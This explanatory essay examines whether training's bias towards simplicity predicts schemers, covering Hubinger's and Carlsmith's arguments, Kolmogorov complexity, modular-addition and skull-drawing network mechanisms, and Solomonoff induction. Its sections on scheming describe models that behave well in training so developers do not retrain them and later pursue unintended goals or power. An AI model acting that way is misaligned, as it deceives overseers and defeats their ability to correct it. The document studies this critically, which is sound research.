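# What "simple" means for a neural network: description length, parameter volume, flatness, weight norm and compressibility

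## The claim that training favours simple goals, and the ambiguity in it

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training process to find simple solutions when many solutions fit the training data equally well. Machine learning researchers use it to explain why neural networks do well on examples they weren't trained on. Some AI safety researchers also use it to predict which goals an AI system will acquire. They reason that if training favours simple solutions, it will favour simple goals, and that a system with the wrong simple goal could be dangerous. But "simple" has several technical meanings, including a short program, a small circuit, a large region of parameter space, a flat minimum and small weights. A solution can be simple in one of these senses and complex in another, so a prediction about goals depends on which sense it uses.

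### Networks, training and what the data leave open

A neural network is a fixed formula, called its architecture, with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A very small network might take a number x and compute w₂ · max(0, w₁x), where w₁ and w₂ are the parameters. Large language models are formulas of the same general kind with billions of parameters or more.

Training usually starts from random parameters. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of training examples. Gradient descent computes whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. In practice, training takes many steps and uses a small random batch of examples for each, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In reinforcement learning, training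 raises a reward instead of lowering a loss.

Every setting of the parameters produces a function, which maps every possible input to an output. This parameter-function map is many-to-one, since different settings can produce the same function. In the small network above, the settings w₁ = 1, w₂ = 6 and w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 both return 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Some functions are produced by far more settings than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), summarising earlier work by Pérez and colleagues, reports that random parameters produce some functions orders of magnitude more often than others.

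Training data rarely settle which function a network should compute. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) studies Boolean functions, which can be counted because each one gives a yes-or-no answer to every string of n zeros and ones. There are 2ⁿ strings, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions. For n = 7, there are 128 inputs and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions. If a network is trained on 64 of the inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the data perfectly but disagree about the other 64.

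Real architectures do not rule out most of the solutions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. The best-known evidence is a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews for philosophers. Zhang's group replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. Popular networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although the same networks classified new images well after training on the true labels. So the networks could have memorised the true labels too, and something other than the fit to the data steered them to a better solution. Inductive bias is the name for whatever makes training return one solution rather than another that fits equally well. In linear regression with at least as many features as examples, mathematicians know exactly what this bias is, because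 SGD started from zero returns the perfect fit whose weights are smallest overall. The inductive bias of deep networks is much less well understood.

### The argument from simplicity to scheming

The intended goal of an AI system is the one its developers want training to instil. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training to achieve a goal its developers did not intend. For instance, a model that cares about collecting gold coins over the long run might be helpful while its developers can still retrain it, so that it can collect coins later. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) defines schemers slightly more narrowly, as models that behave well in training to gain power for themselves or for other AIs.

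The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave the best-known version of the simplicity argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He assumes that training is so varied and demanding that any model that does well must fully understand what its developers want. Given this assumption, his argument has four premises.

1. Several kinds of model score equally well in training. A model that pursues the intended goal for its own sake and a schemer act alike for as long as training lasts.
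2. Among models that score equally well, training prefers the simpler.
3. The models differ only in the complexity of their goals. All of them need the same knowledge of the world and the same procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal.
4. The simplest goal that earns high reward is more likely to belong to a schemer. A model that pursues the intended goal must contain that goal in full, however complicated it is, while almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well.

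It follows that training is more likely to produce a schemer than a model with the intended goal. Hubinger treats a model's complexity as the sum of the complexities of its world model, its optimisation procedure and its goal, and the first two terms cancel when two models are compared. He offers this as a convenient simplification and doubts that real models divide so neatly into these parts.

The first premise is the least contested. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the same point, that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour afterwards, depending on what motivated it. Hubinger gives the example of a classifier that learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the classifier could sort by colour or by shape. The training data fit both rules, but Hubinger says it always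 sorts by colour.

The argument first depends on the meaning of "simple" in its second premise. Hubinger confines this argument to what he calls a low path dependence world, where similar training runs converge on essentially the same solution. He leaned slightly towards thinking that the actual world is like this, and he had a separate argument, not based on simplicity, in case it is not. There is evidence against convergence. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes underspecification, in which models with similar accuracy on familiar data can differ substantially on data of another kind. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that changing the random starting parameters, or merely the order of the training examples, often moved accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by 10% or more, and in the extreme case by over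 90%. At least on those tasks, such results rule out the view that every run ends at the one simplest solution. Training could still favour simplicity, since several solutions might be about equally simple.

The third premise applies "simple" to only one part of a model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that talk of a "simplicity prior" in this debate usually concerns the goal alone, not the whole configuration of weights that produces the goal-directed behaviour. The goal could be simple even if the whole configuration is not. Carlsmith suggests that a schemer's extra reasoning, about why to play along and when to stop, might itself take up parameters. Hubinger answers that such reasoning uses computation while the model runs and need not be stored in the weights. If he is right, a schemer is slower but no more complex, though neither of them has a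 measurement to settle the question.

By the fourth premise, "simple" has changed meaning. Hubinger first defines simplicity as the length of the code needed to write down a model's algorithm. He then treats it as how precisely one must aim to hit a model in the space of all models, and estimates that by counting the models of each kind. After that he compares only the simplest goal of each kind, because the simplest member dominates when probability falls steeply with complexity. But counting the members of a class is different from measuring its simplest member. Nearly all strings of a thousand zeros and ones lack any pattern, so the patternless strings form an enormous class, yet each takes about a thousand bits to describe. The string of a thousand zeros is the only one of its kind and takes only a few bits. A large number of possible schemers therefore does not make any particular schemer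 simple. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* separately criticises the counting step.

The size of the difference in complexity matters as much as its direction. If each extra bit of complexity halves the probability of a solution, a schemer that is 10 bits simpler than its rival is about a thousand times more likely. Hubinger thought that fairly modest changes in training might overcome a gap of about that size, whereas a gap of 10,000 bits could require a completely different way of training. He did not claim to know which is the case. Nobody can start to estimate the gap without first specifying what the bits measure.

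### Three meanings of "simple"

In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of the same 2023 report, Carlsmith complains that discussions of this topic are often vague on that point, and distinguishes three notions of simplicity.

Re-writing simplicity is the length of a network's algorithm when someone rewrites it as ordinary code. For example, a network that returns the largest of ten numbers can be rewritten in Python as `max(x)`, which is six characters, however untidy the network's parameters look. Hubinger's official definition uses this notion, which is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference machine. It assumes that the network implements some algorithm more abstract than its list of parameters, since otherwise the rewriting would just copy the network out. The length also depends on the language. Without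 a built-in maximum, the program needs a loop and a comparison and is several times longer. The usual reply is that changing the language adds at most a constant to every length. Carlsmith is not sure when such constants can be ignored, and the worry seems fair when comparing two goals that may differ by only a few bits.

Parameter simplicity is, roughly, how few parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. A network can find the larger of two numbers a and b by computing b + max(0, a − b), which takes very few parameters. For longer lists, an ordinary feed-forward network, which has no loops, needs separate parameters for each input number, so a list of a thousand takes many times more parameters than a list of ten. The Python program is six characters long for either list, so the longer task is more complex only when complexity is measured in parameters.

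Carlsmith prefers to work with parameter simplicity, although the notion is vague, because it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of language and it refers to a resource that really is limited during SGD training. It also suggests a mechanism for the second premise: an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other tasks, which should raise reward. He finds this the most compelling reason to think that simplicity matters at all. The reason is still informal, and a bare count of parameters can mislead. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the family of curves sin(αx), which has only one parameter, α, but can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of suitable sets of points of any size, because the digits of α can hold the complexity.

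A hypothesis is simpler in the trivial sense if it is more probable. Carlsmith's example is a murder in a town of a thousand people, 500 of them men, where everyone is equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" has probability one half, so confirming it takes one bit of evidence, which is enough to halve the possibilities. If only eight of the men have brown hair and a dog, "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" has probability 8 in 1,000, and confirming it takes about seven bits. Calling the first hypothesis simpler in this sense means only that it was more probable before any evidence came in.

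With this meaning, Hubinger's argument is circular. The complexity of a model m is −log₂ P(m), where P(m) is the probability that training returns m. The second premise, that training favours simpler models, then means that training is more likely to return the models it is more likely to return. This is true of any training process, including one that favours enormous and convoluted programs. The fourth premise, that schemers have the simpler goals, then means that training is more likely to return schemers, which is the argument's conclusion.

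The claim can be tested if we define a measure of simplicity without reference to what training returns, and then check whether training favours whatever scores well on it. Occam's razor, read as a substantive principle, similarly holds that hypotheses that are simpler by some independent standard are more likely to be true. Carlsmith cites experiments that use such a measure, in which randomly initialised networks computed a function more often the more a standard compression method could shorten the list of its outputs. Because the measure was independent, the experiments could have found the opposite. However, the result concerns functions from bits to bits, and applying it to goals requires a further step.

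### Is there one simplicity behind the measures?

Switching between meanings of "simple" would do little harm if all the measures tracked the same thing. Carlsmith uses the term "simplicity realism" for the view that simplicity is objective and independent of any programming language, and that the various metrics measure it imperfectly. He suspects that much technical discussion assumes this view. His impression is that different metrics often agree, but he grants that this could have many explanations and does not assume that realism is true. Some theorems also connect particular measures, though each links one pair and holds under stated conditions. For example, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small already amounts to a very strong preference for short programs.

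Sterkenburg and colleagues are more sceptical. An encoding that makes one hypothesis short can be exchanged for another that makes it long, so they hold that whether an individual model is simple depends on the encoding. They also know of no theorem linking an individual model's simplicity to good performance on new data, comparable to the classical theorems about restricted classes of models, and they say the word "simplicity" has been used in place of one. The argument about goals does not need that theorem, because it concerns only what training produces, not whether the result predicts well. But it does need a link between a specified measure of simplicity and what training produces, and the good reputation of Occam's razor does not establish that link. Carlsmith notes that if SGD favours simple patterns because patterns in the world tend to be simple, the explanation does not easily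 extend to goals, since (leaving some forms of moral realism aside) there is no true goal for a simple guess to match.

He thinks schemers can probably have somewhat simpler goals than other models, but that the differences may be very small. He gives the simplicity argument little independent weight in his estimate of an about 25% chance that the kind of training he considers would produce a schemer.

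Researchers have not agreed on one measure of simplicity bias either. For image classifiers alone, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists earlier measures based on low-dimensional projections of the input, the straightness of the boundary between classes, and accuracy with spurious versus reliable features, and then proposes another based on frequency. The more general measures describe different kinds of things, and none of them, as they stand, describes a property of a goal.

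| Measure | What it measures | Property of | Depends also on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Length of the shortest program that computes the function | A function | The reference machine |
| Circuit size | Number of elementary operations in the smallest circuit that computes the function | A function | The operations allowed |
| Parameter-space volume | Share of parameter settings that compute the function, or nearly so | A function | The architecture and the distribution over parameters |
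| Minimum description length | Bits for the model plus bits for the data given the model | A dataset | The models considered and the code for them |
| Local learning coefficient | How fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed extra loss goes to zero | A parameter setting | The architecture and the loss, hence the data |
| Flatness | How little the loss rises when the parameters move slightly | A parameter setting | The loss and the way the network is written |
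| Weight norm | Overall size of the parameters | A parameter setting | The choice of norm |
| Compressibility | How few bits suffice to store the trained network with its loss inside a set tolerance | A parameter setting | The compression method, the data and the tolerance |

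## A simple function and a simple mechanism are different things

Hubinger measures a model's simplicity by the length of the algorithm that its weights implement. The experiments with Boolean functions instead measure the complexity of the function that a network computes. A network can compute a simple function in a complicated way, so evidence that training favours simple functions is not by itself evidence that it favours simple algorithms.

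### Function, training behaviour and mechanism

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the absolute value, y = |x|, as a small example. Suppose every training example has an x between −1 and 1. On that interval, |x| is identical to a triangle wave that rises and falls forever, so nothing measured on the training inputs alone can tell the two functions apart. They differ outside the interval. At x = 2, for example, the absolute value is 2 and the wave is back at 0.

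The mechanism is the computation that leads from x to y. One network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with one unit for positive x and one for negative x. Another can contain the same two units plus a thousand more in pairs that cancel out, and still return |x| for every x. Different parameters can also implement the same mechanism. In the small network of the previous section, the parameter settings (1, 6) and (2, 3) perform the same operations in the same order.

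One inequality connects the complexity of a function with the length of its mechanisms. Let M be any mechanism for a function f, written out in some fixed notation, and let ℓ(M) be its length in bits. Then

K(f) ≤ ℓ(M) + c.

The constant c is the length of an interpreter, a program that reads the notation and carries out the computation. The interpreter followed by M is a program for f, so the shortest program for f cannot be longer than the two together. The constant depends on the notation but not on f or M.

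A short mechanism therefore guarantees a simple function. The converse is false, because we can make ℓ(M) as large as we like by adding more cancelling pairs, without changing K(f).

A simple function f behaves simply on the training inputs, because a program for f and the list of training inputs are enough to compute the training outputs. The converse is again false. If the training inputs all lie between −1 and 1, a function can equal |x| on that interval and follow no pattern elsewhere.

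### Counting the bits in modular addition

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With p = 113, each input is a whole number from 0 to 112, and there are 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs.

A lookup table lists the answer for every pair. Each answer takes 7 bits, because 7 bits can distinguish 128 values, so the whole table takes 89,383 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The rule `(a+b)%113` has nine characters, which is 72 bits at 8 bits per character. The table is about 1,240 times as long as the rule, yet both give the same answer for every pair. The Kolmogorov complexity of this function is at most 72 bits plus a constant, even when a network computes it by storing the whole table.

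Most ways of filling in the table have no such shortcut. The table can be filled in 113 to the power 12,769 ways, or about 2 to the power 87,087, and there are too few short programs for each way to have its own. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than 87,087 bits. For nearly all of these functions, then, looking up the answer is about as short as any mechanism can be.

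Now suppose that the training examples include only the 6,441 pairs whose sum is below 113. The rule `a+b`, at 24 bits, fits them all, and so does `(a+b)%113`, at 72 bits. So does a table with the right answers for these pairs and random answers for the other 6,328, which would typically need over 43,000 bits. Of these three functions, a preference for simple functions would favor plain addition, which gives 200 for 100 + 100, where the modular rule gives 87.

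### Clocks and pizzas

Trained networks use neither the table nor the nine-character rule to add modulo p. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to add modulo 59. A transformer's attention component sets how strongly each part of the input influences the result. The researchers compared a standard transformer with one in which they held these strengths constant.

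The two networks that the researchers examined most closely both represent a number t as a point on a circle, at the angle wt, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/59. The researchers concluded that the standard network adds the angles for the two inputs, a and b, like a clock hand moving forward, and they call this the Clock algorithm. It requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which attention makes possible. The score for a candidate answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

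The network with constant attention takes the midpoint of the two points instead. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which thin slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. This Pizza algorithm needs absolute values but no multiplication. Its score for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)). The extra factor is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Using several circles with different values of w compensates for this. With only one circle kept, the network's accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

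The extra factor also let Zhong and colleagues tell the algorithms apart. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b in the constant-attention network and much less in the standard one. When they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula. As they moved attention gradually from constant to standard, networks switched rather sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. Some networks seemed to mix the two. About two thirds of the one-layer networks that got every held-out pair right did not arrange the numbers in circles.

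The Clock and Pizza networks compute the same function if the output is the final answer, but not if it is the full list of scores, because the Pizza scores contain a factor that the Clock scores lack.

Later work disputes how different the two mechanisms are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat Clock and Pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm. Units with the same frequency w pick out a set of candidates that contains the answer, and combining the sets for several frequencies identifies the answer. They compare Clock and Pizza to two versions of the same search procedure, one written with a linked list and the other with a queue. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of networks and re-examined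 trained models that Zhong's group had published. They found the Pizza's disc of midpoints in the supposed Clock networks too, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

That is strong evidence against the original contrast, but it isn't evidence that each function has only one mechanism. Networks that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus (the surface of a ring), while those that received them added together or passed through attention formed a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assign both shapes to one family, because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc. So whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how much detail the description keeps. The length of the mechanism also depends on this, since an abstract template takes fewer bits than a full account of what every unit does. Using Hubinger's measure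 therefore requires choosing a level of description as well as a programming language.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The clearest case of one function with two mechanisms comes from networks that draw pictures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its whole function. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents from 15 candidates while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them. The researchers converted this network to a standard layered one, then trained the same architecture from new random weights with SGD until it drew what looked like the same skull.

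Each internal unit also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could plot each unit's output as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The SGD network's pictures are an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the output layer. When the researchers varied one weight at a time, some weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, whereas every weight in the SGD network only distorted the picture. They call the SGD network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle a single regularity, such as symmetry, and entangled because the parts that handle unrelated features interfere with each other.

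Examining single units could miss an orderly structure that is spread over combinations of units. Kumar and colleagues therefore plotted the combinations that account for most of the variation, and also moved the weights in random directions. The SGD network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

Later work suggests that gradient descent need not end in such disorder. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's wiring, retrained the remaining weights and obtained partly symmetric units. They also took a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its internal patterns more regular. This worked well only at certain depths, and three standard pruning methods that left equally few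 weights did not produce the same order. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network to draw a butterfly and penalised it when a second network failed to compress its internal activity. It drew almost the same butterfly as an ordinary network, with much more regular internals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a repeat of Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human breeders, which produced a skull network less fractured than the SGD one but not neatly divided into eyes and mouth. These results weaken the claim that SGD inevitably produces disorder, and they add to the evidence that networks can draw the same picture by different mechanisms.

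It is much less clear whether large language models are fractured. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. This is a small sample of behaviour, and the skull networks show that behaviour is a poor guide to mechanism. Kumar and colleagues also cite studies that looked inside language models and found collections of narrow rules for arithmetic. But *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B used the same base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours.

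### Why the distinction matters for goals

The rules `a+b` and `(a+b)%113` give the same outputs in training if every training sum is below 113. A schemer and a model with the intended goal likewise give the same outputs on every training input, so the simplicity of those outputs cannot distinguish them. Any difference in simplicity has to lie in their functions on other inputs or in their mechanisms.

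Comparing two networks on ordinary inputs can easily miss differences on other inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, trained an image classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as the digit 9. Comparing its outputs on ordinary images before and after this training did not reveal the change. They detected it with a measure computed directly from the weights. This measure is available only for networks that use multiplications in place of the usual non-linear operations. It still compares functions, and by design it does not depend on whether one unit or many carry out a computation, so it would not distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms.

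A claim about what a model wants usually concerns the mechanism too. Imagine a lookup table that lists what a coin-collecting agent would do in every possible situation. It behaves exactly like the agent, but no part of it represents coins or compares ways of getting them. Someone who thinks that wanting is only a pattern of behaviour could say that the table wants coins. But Hubinger's argument adds up the complexities of a world model, an optimisation procedure and a goal, and the table has no such parts to add up. (Whether anyone can locate a goal inside a real network is a further question.)

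The mechanism also affects how a model changes with further training. Lehman and Stanley started with networks that computed |x| equally well on the training range, some built by hand from the two-unit formula and others trained with SGD. They then trained each network on positive inputs only, lowering the target's slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and raising it again, 20 times. On negative inputs, which were not in this training, the hand-built networks stayed much closer to |x|. They lost this advantage when the new target was a sawtooth wave, which did not fit their built-in symmetry. Two AI systems that behave identically could likewise respond differently to the same corrective training.

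The SGD skull appears to be a simple function that a network computes with a complicated mechanism. So anyone who predicts a simple goal from a bias towards simple functions must also assume that trained networks tend to compute simple functions with simple mechanisms.

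## Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of programming language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language. For example, the rule `(a+b)%113` would be longer in a language without Python's remainder operator. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice matters, but the limit is too loose to determine which of two similar goals is simpler.

### The shortest program

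Let U be a reference machine, a universal computer that reads a program as a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s is the length of the shortest program that makes U print s:

K_U(s) = min { |p| : U(p) = s },

where |p| is the length of p in bits. For a function f, K_U(f) is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x. How long the program runs makes no difference.

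A universal computer can imitate any other computer V once it has read a suitable interpreter. Write K_U(V) for the length of the shortest such interpreter. The invariance theorem, in the form given by Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, is

K_U(s) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(s).

The proof uses simulation, like the argument about mechanisms in the previous section. U prints s when given its interpreter for V followed by the shortest program for s on V, so the shortest program for s on U cannot be longer than the two together. The same argument works with U and V exchanged, so the two complexities of s never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter, a constant that does not depend on s.

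No program can compute K. Suppose that a program of 10,000 bits did. With a few hundred more bits, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a million. That string would then have a program of under 11,000 bits, which contradicts its complexity of over a million. (If the program for K were longer, a higher threshold would give the same contradiction.)

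Any program that prints s gives an upper bound on K(s), equal to the program's length. Further searching may lower the bound, but in general nobody can tell when it has reached K(s), because some shorter programs are still running and there is no general method for determining which of them will ever stop.

Researchers therefore often use a compression method instead. Lempel-Ziv methods, which zip files use, replace repeated stretches of a string with references to earlier ones. If such a method shortens s to m bits, K(s) is at most m plus the length of the decompressor. If it fails to shorten s, K(s) may still be small. For example, a short program prints the first million binary digits of π, but Lempel-Ziv barely compresses them because they contain hardly more repetition than coin tosses do. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* measured complexity with a method of this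 type. Its experiments are good evidence that random parameters favour functions whose lists of outputs contain a lot of repetition. They can't show whether random parameters also favour functions that have short programs but irregular-looking outputs.

### Two goals and a gap of 20 bits

Imagine two languages for writing down goals. Each needs 60 bits for "bring about as much as possible of the following". Language 1 has a 10-bit word for gold coins but takes 30 bits to spell out what following the developers' instructions means. In Language 2, these two lengths are reversed. Suppose neither language has a shorter way to write either goal.

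| | Coin goal | Instruction goal | Simpler goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 70 bits | 90 bits | Coins, by 20 bits |
| Language 2 | 90 bits | 70 bits | Instructions, by 20 bits |

Suppose also that an interpreter for either language takes 40 bits to write in the other, mostly to define the missing word. By the invariance theorem, each goal's complexity can then differ by at most 40 bits between the languages. Each differs by only 20, but that is enough to reverse which goal is simpler. If every extra bit halves a goal's probability, the coin goal is about a million times more likely than the instruction goal under Language 1 and about a million times less likely under Language 2.

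In general, the gap between two goals can shift by up to the combined length of the two interpreters. Interpreters for practical programming languages usually take thousands of bits or more, so the theorem allows much larger reversals than this one.

People often ignore the constant because it becomes negligible for long strings. If two machines differ by at most 1,000 bits, that is 0.01% of the complexity of a string that needs ten million. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this argument depends on fixing the two machines first and then letting the string grow. If we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference can be arbitrarily large. Comparing goals is like the second case, because the goals do not get longer. The comparison also depends on the difference between two complexities, so an uncertainty of 1,000 bits outweighs a difference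 of 20 bits however large the complexities are.

The real gap may well be small. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals. Each can be labelled with at most 50 bits, so by this rough estimate, choosing the simplest schemer's goal over a typical alternative saves no more than about 50 bits.

More data can make up for a bad choice of language when the task is prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall a theorem about a predictor that favours sequences with short programs. On a sequence that follows a computable rule, the predictor's number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the language therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence is. But more data doesn't help to choose between two goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout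 training, because both fit every observation equally well. The ratio between their probabilities never changes, so a million-to-one preference that comes from the language remains after training.

### The search for a natural machine

One reply is that some machines are more natural than others. Müller gives an extreme example of an unnatural one. On an ordinary machine, a string s of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. On a second machine, the one-bit program 0 prints s, and any program that starts with 1 runs on the ordinary machine with the 1 removed. The second machine is also universal. It gives s a complexity of one bit and adds at most one bit to the complexity of every other string.

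The second machine looks contrived, and Müller tried to formalize that impression. The contrived machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. So perhaps a machine is unnatural if other machines need many bits to imitate it. Müller defined a random walk on the universal machines. At each step, the current machine is fed a random bit, and the walk moves to the machine that has already read that bit, provided it is still universal. If the walk settled into visiting each machine a fixed share of the time, those shares would be natural weights for averaging over machines.

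The random walk between universal computers doesn't always settle into stable shares. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal computers in which the walk passes from the i-th to the next with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least that chance of never coming back. Some restricted sets of computers do have stable shares, but then the answer depends on which set one picks. Müller argues that every other attempt to find a natural choice of computer will face the same difficulty, because the strings that a computer prints are names for things, and swapping the names by a computable rule gives another, equally natural set of computers.

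Even excluding contrived machines would not settle which of the two goals is simpler, because Languages 1 and 2 differ by one built-in word each and neither looks contrived.

Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, follow an arbitrary computable rule of behaviour, such as always doing nothing. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight that depends on the length of its program, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any such rule, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior (a set of weights that gives every environment some chance) that puts a great deal of weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. With this prior, AIXI obeys the rule for as long as it expects doing so to bring more than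 some small amount of reward ε. Because it never departs from the rule, it never observes any evidence that departing would be safe.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. A predictor learns the right answer at each step whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Making the agent explore more reduces the problem, though this can lower its reward or be dangerous.

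Leike and Hutter also consider admitting only machines with short interpreters to and from some standard machine, but the standard machine must still be chosen. The restriction may not even exclude the bad machine they construct. For ε = 1/1000, the bad machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the good one. For the good machine to imitate the bad one, the interpreter needs little more than descriptions of the good machine, the rule and ε, and the rule "do nothing" is short.

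### The dispute over universal induction

Some researchers still think that a preference for short programs is the main reason learning works. They build on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It assigns a weight to every program for a reference machine, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It then predicts the next observation by taking a weighted average of the predictions from the programs that match the data so far.

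Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, begin with the fact that data alone never favour one prediction over another. Suppose an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Among the functions that fit, equally many give each possible answer for 0. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0, but x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with the remainder taken after division by 19, also fits the data and gives 9. Past success with simple rules cannot justify choosing f(x) = x, because predicting that simple rules will keep working is itself a prediction from limited data. Making any prediction from data therefore requires a bias that does not come from the data.

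They propose a bias towards what is accessible to the learner. They accept that one can describe any set of probabilities as a preference for simplicity by giving the likelier items shorter names, so they do not look for an absolute notion of simplicity. They give the reference machine access to a store q, which holds all the information the learner already has. *Hamlet* is a long text, but a computer with an internet connection can fetch it with one short command, so it is simple relative to that computer's q.

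Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction that has access to q with any rival predictor, on any data. The rival's total loss can be lower by at most the amount of information about the data that is in its code but not in q, plus a constant that depends on the machine. A rival with the test answers written into its code can win, but writing it requires having the answers. They argue that the choice of language then matters less, because q contains any better language available to the learner, and a short pointer is enough to select it.

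Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction tells us much about real learning methods. Its special merit is that it eventually predicts every computable sequence, and no computable method can do this. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence in which each new bit is one the predictor considered no more than 50% likely, so the predictor never learns the sequence. Sterkenburg also argues that any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and time limit. Calling deep learning an approximation of Solomonoff induction would then not distinguish deep learning from any other computable method.

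Applying this to the Lempel-Ziv experiments, he finds it interesting that the probabilities of functions under random parameters track how compressible the functions are by a common method. But he thinks it is not very useful, and perhaps not even meaningful, to treat these probabilities as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. In his view, the networks have one particular bias, and it is more useful to ask which kinds of data suit it.

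Much of the disagreement is about what the theory is for. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a standard for ideal prediction and are cautious about actual networks. They cite evidence that random parameters favour functions that small networks can compute, but leave open whether this extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training.

For predicting goals, Sterkenburg's objection seems to me the stronger one, because the argument depends on a fact about what training does, and a theorem about ideal prediction does not establish that fact.

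The theorem also cannot distinguish between two goals that fit the training data equally well, because it only compares losses on data. To say which goal is simpler, we still have to specify the programming language and the contents of q.

### Languages that fit a transformer

One way to avoid choosing a language by taste is to base it on the network that does the learning. In 2021 Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. Every variable is a sequence with one value for each position in the input. Some instructions change the value at each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward layers do. Others imitate attention. For each position, they select the positions that meet some condition, such as holding the same letter, and average the values there. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of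 layers.

RASP can express some operations that are hard for transformers to learn. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a restricted version, RASP-L, whose numbers are small integers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions. Finding the middle of a list is easy in Python, for example, but it requires a division that RASP-L forbids.

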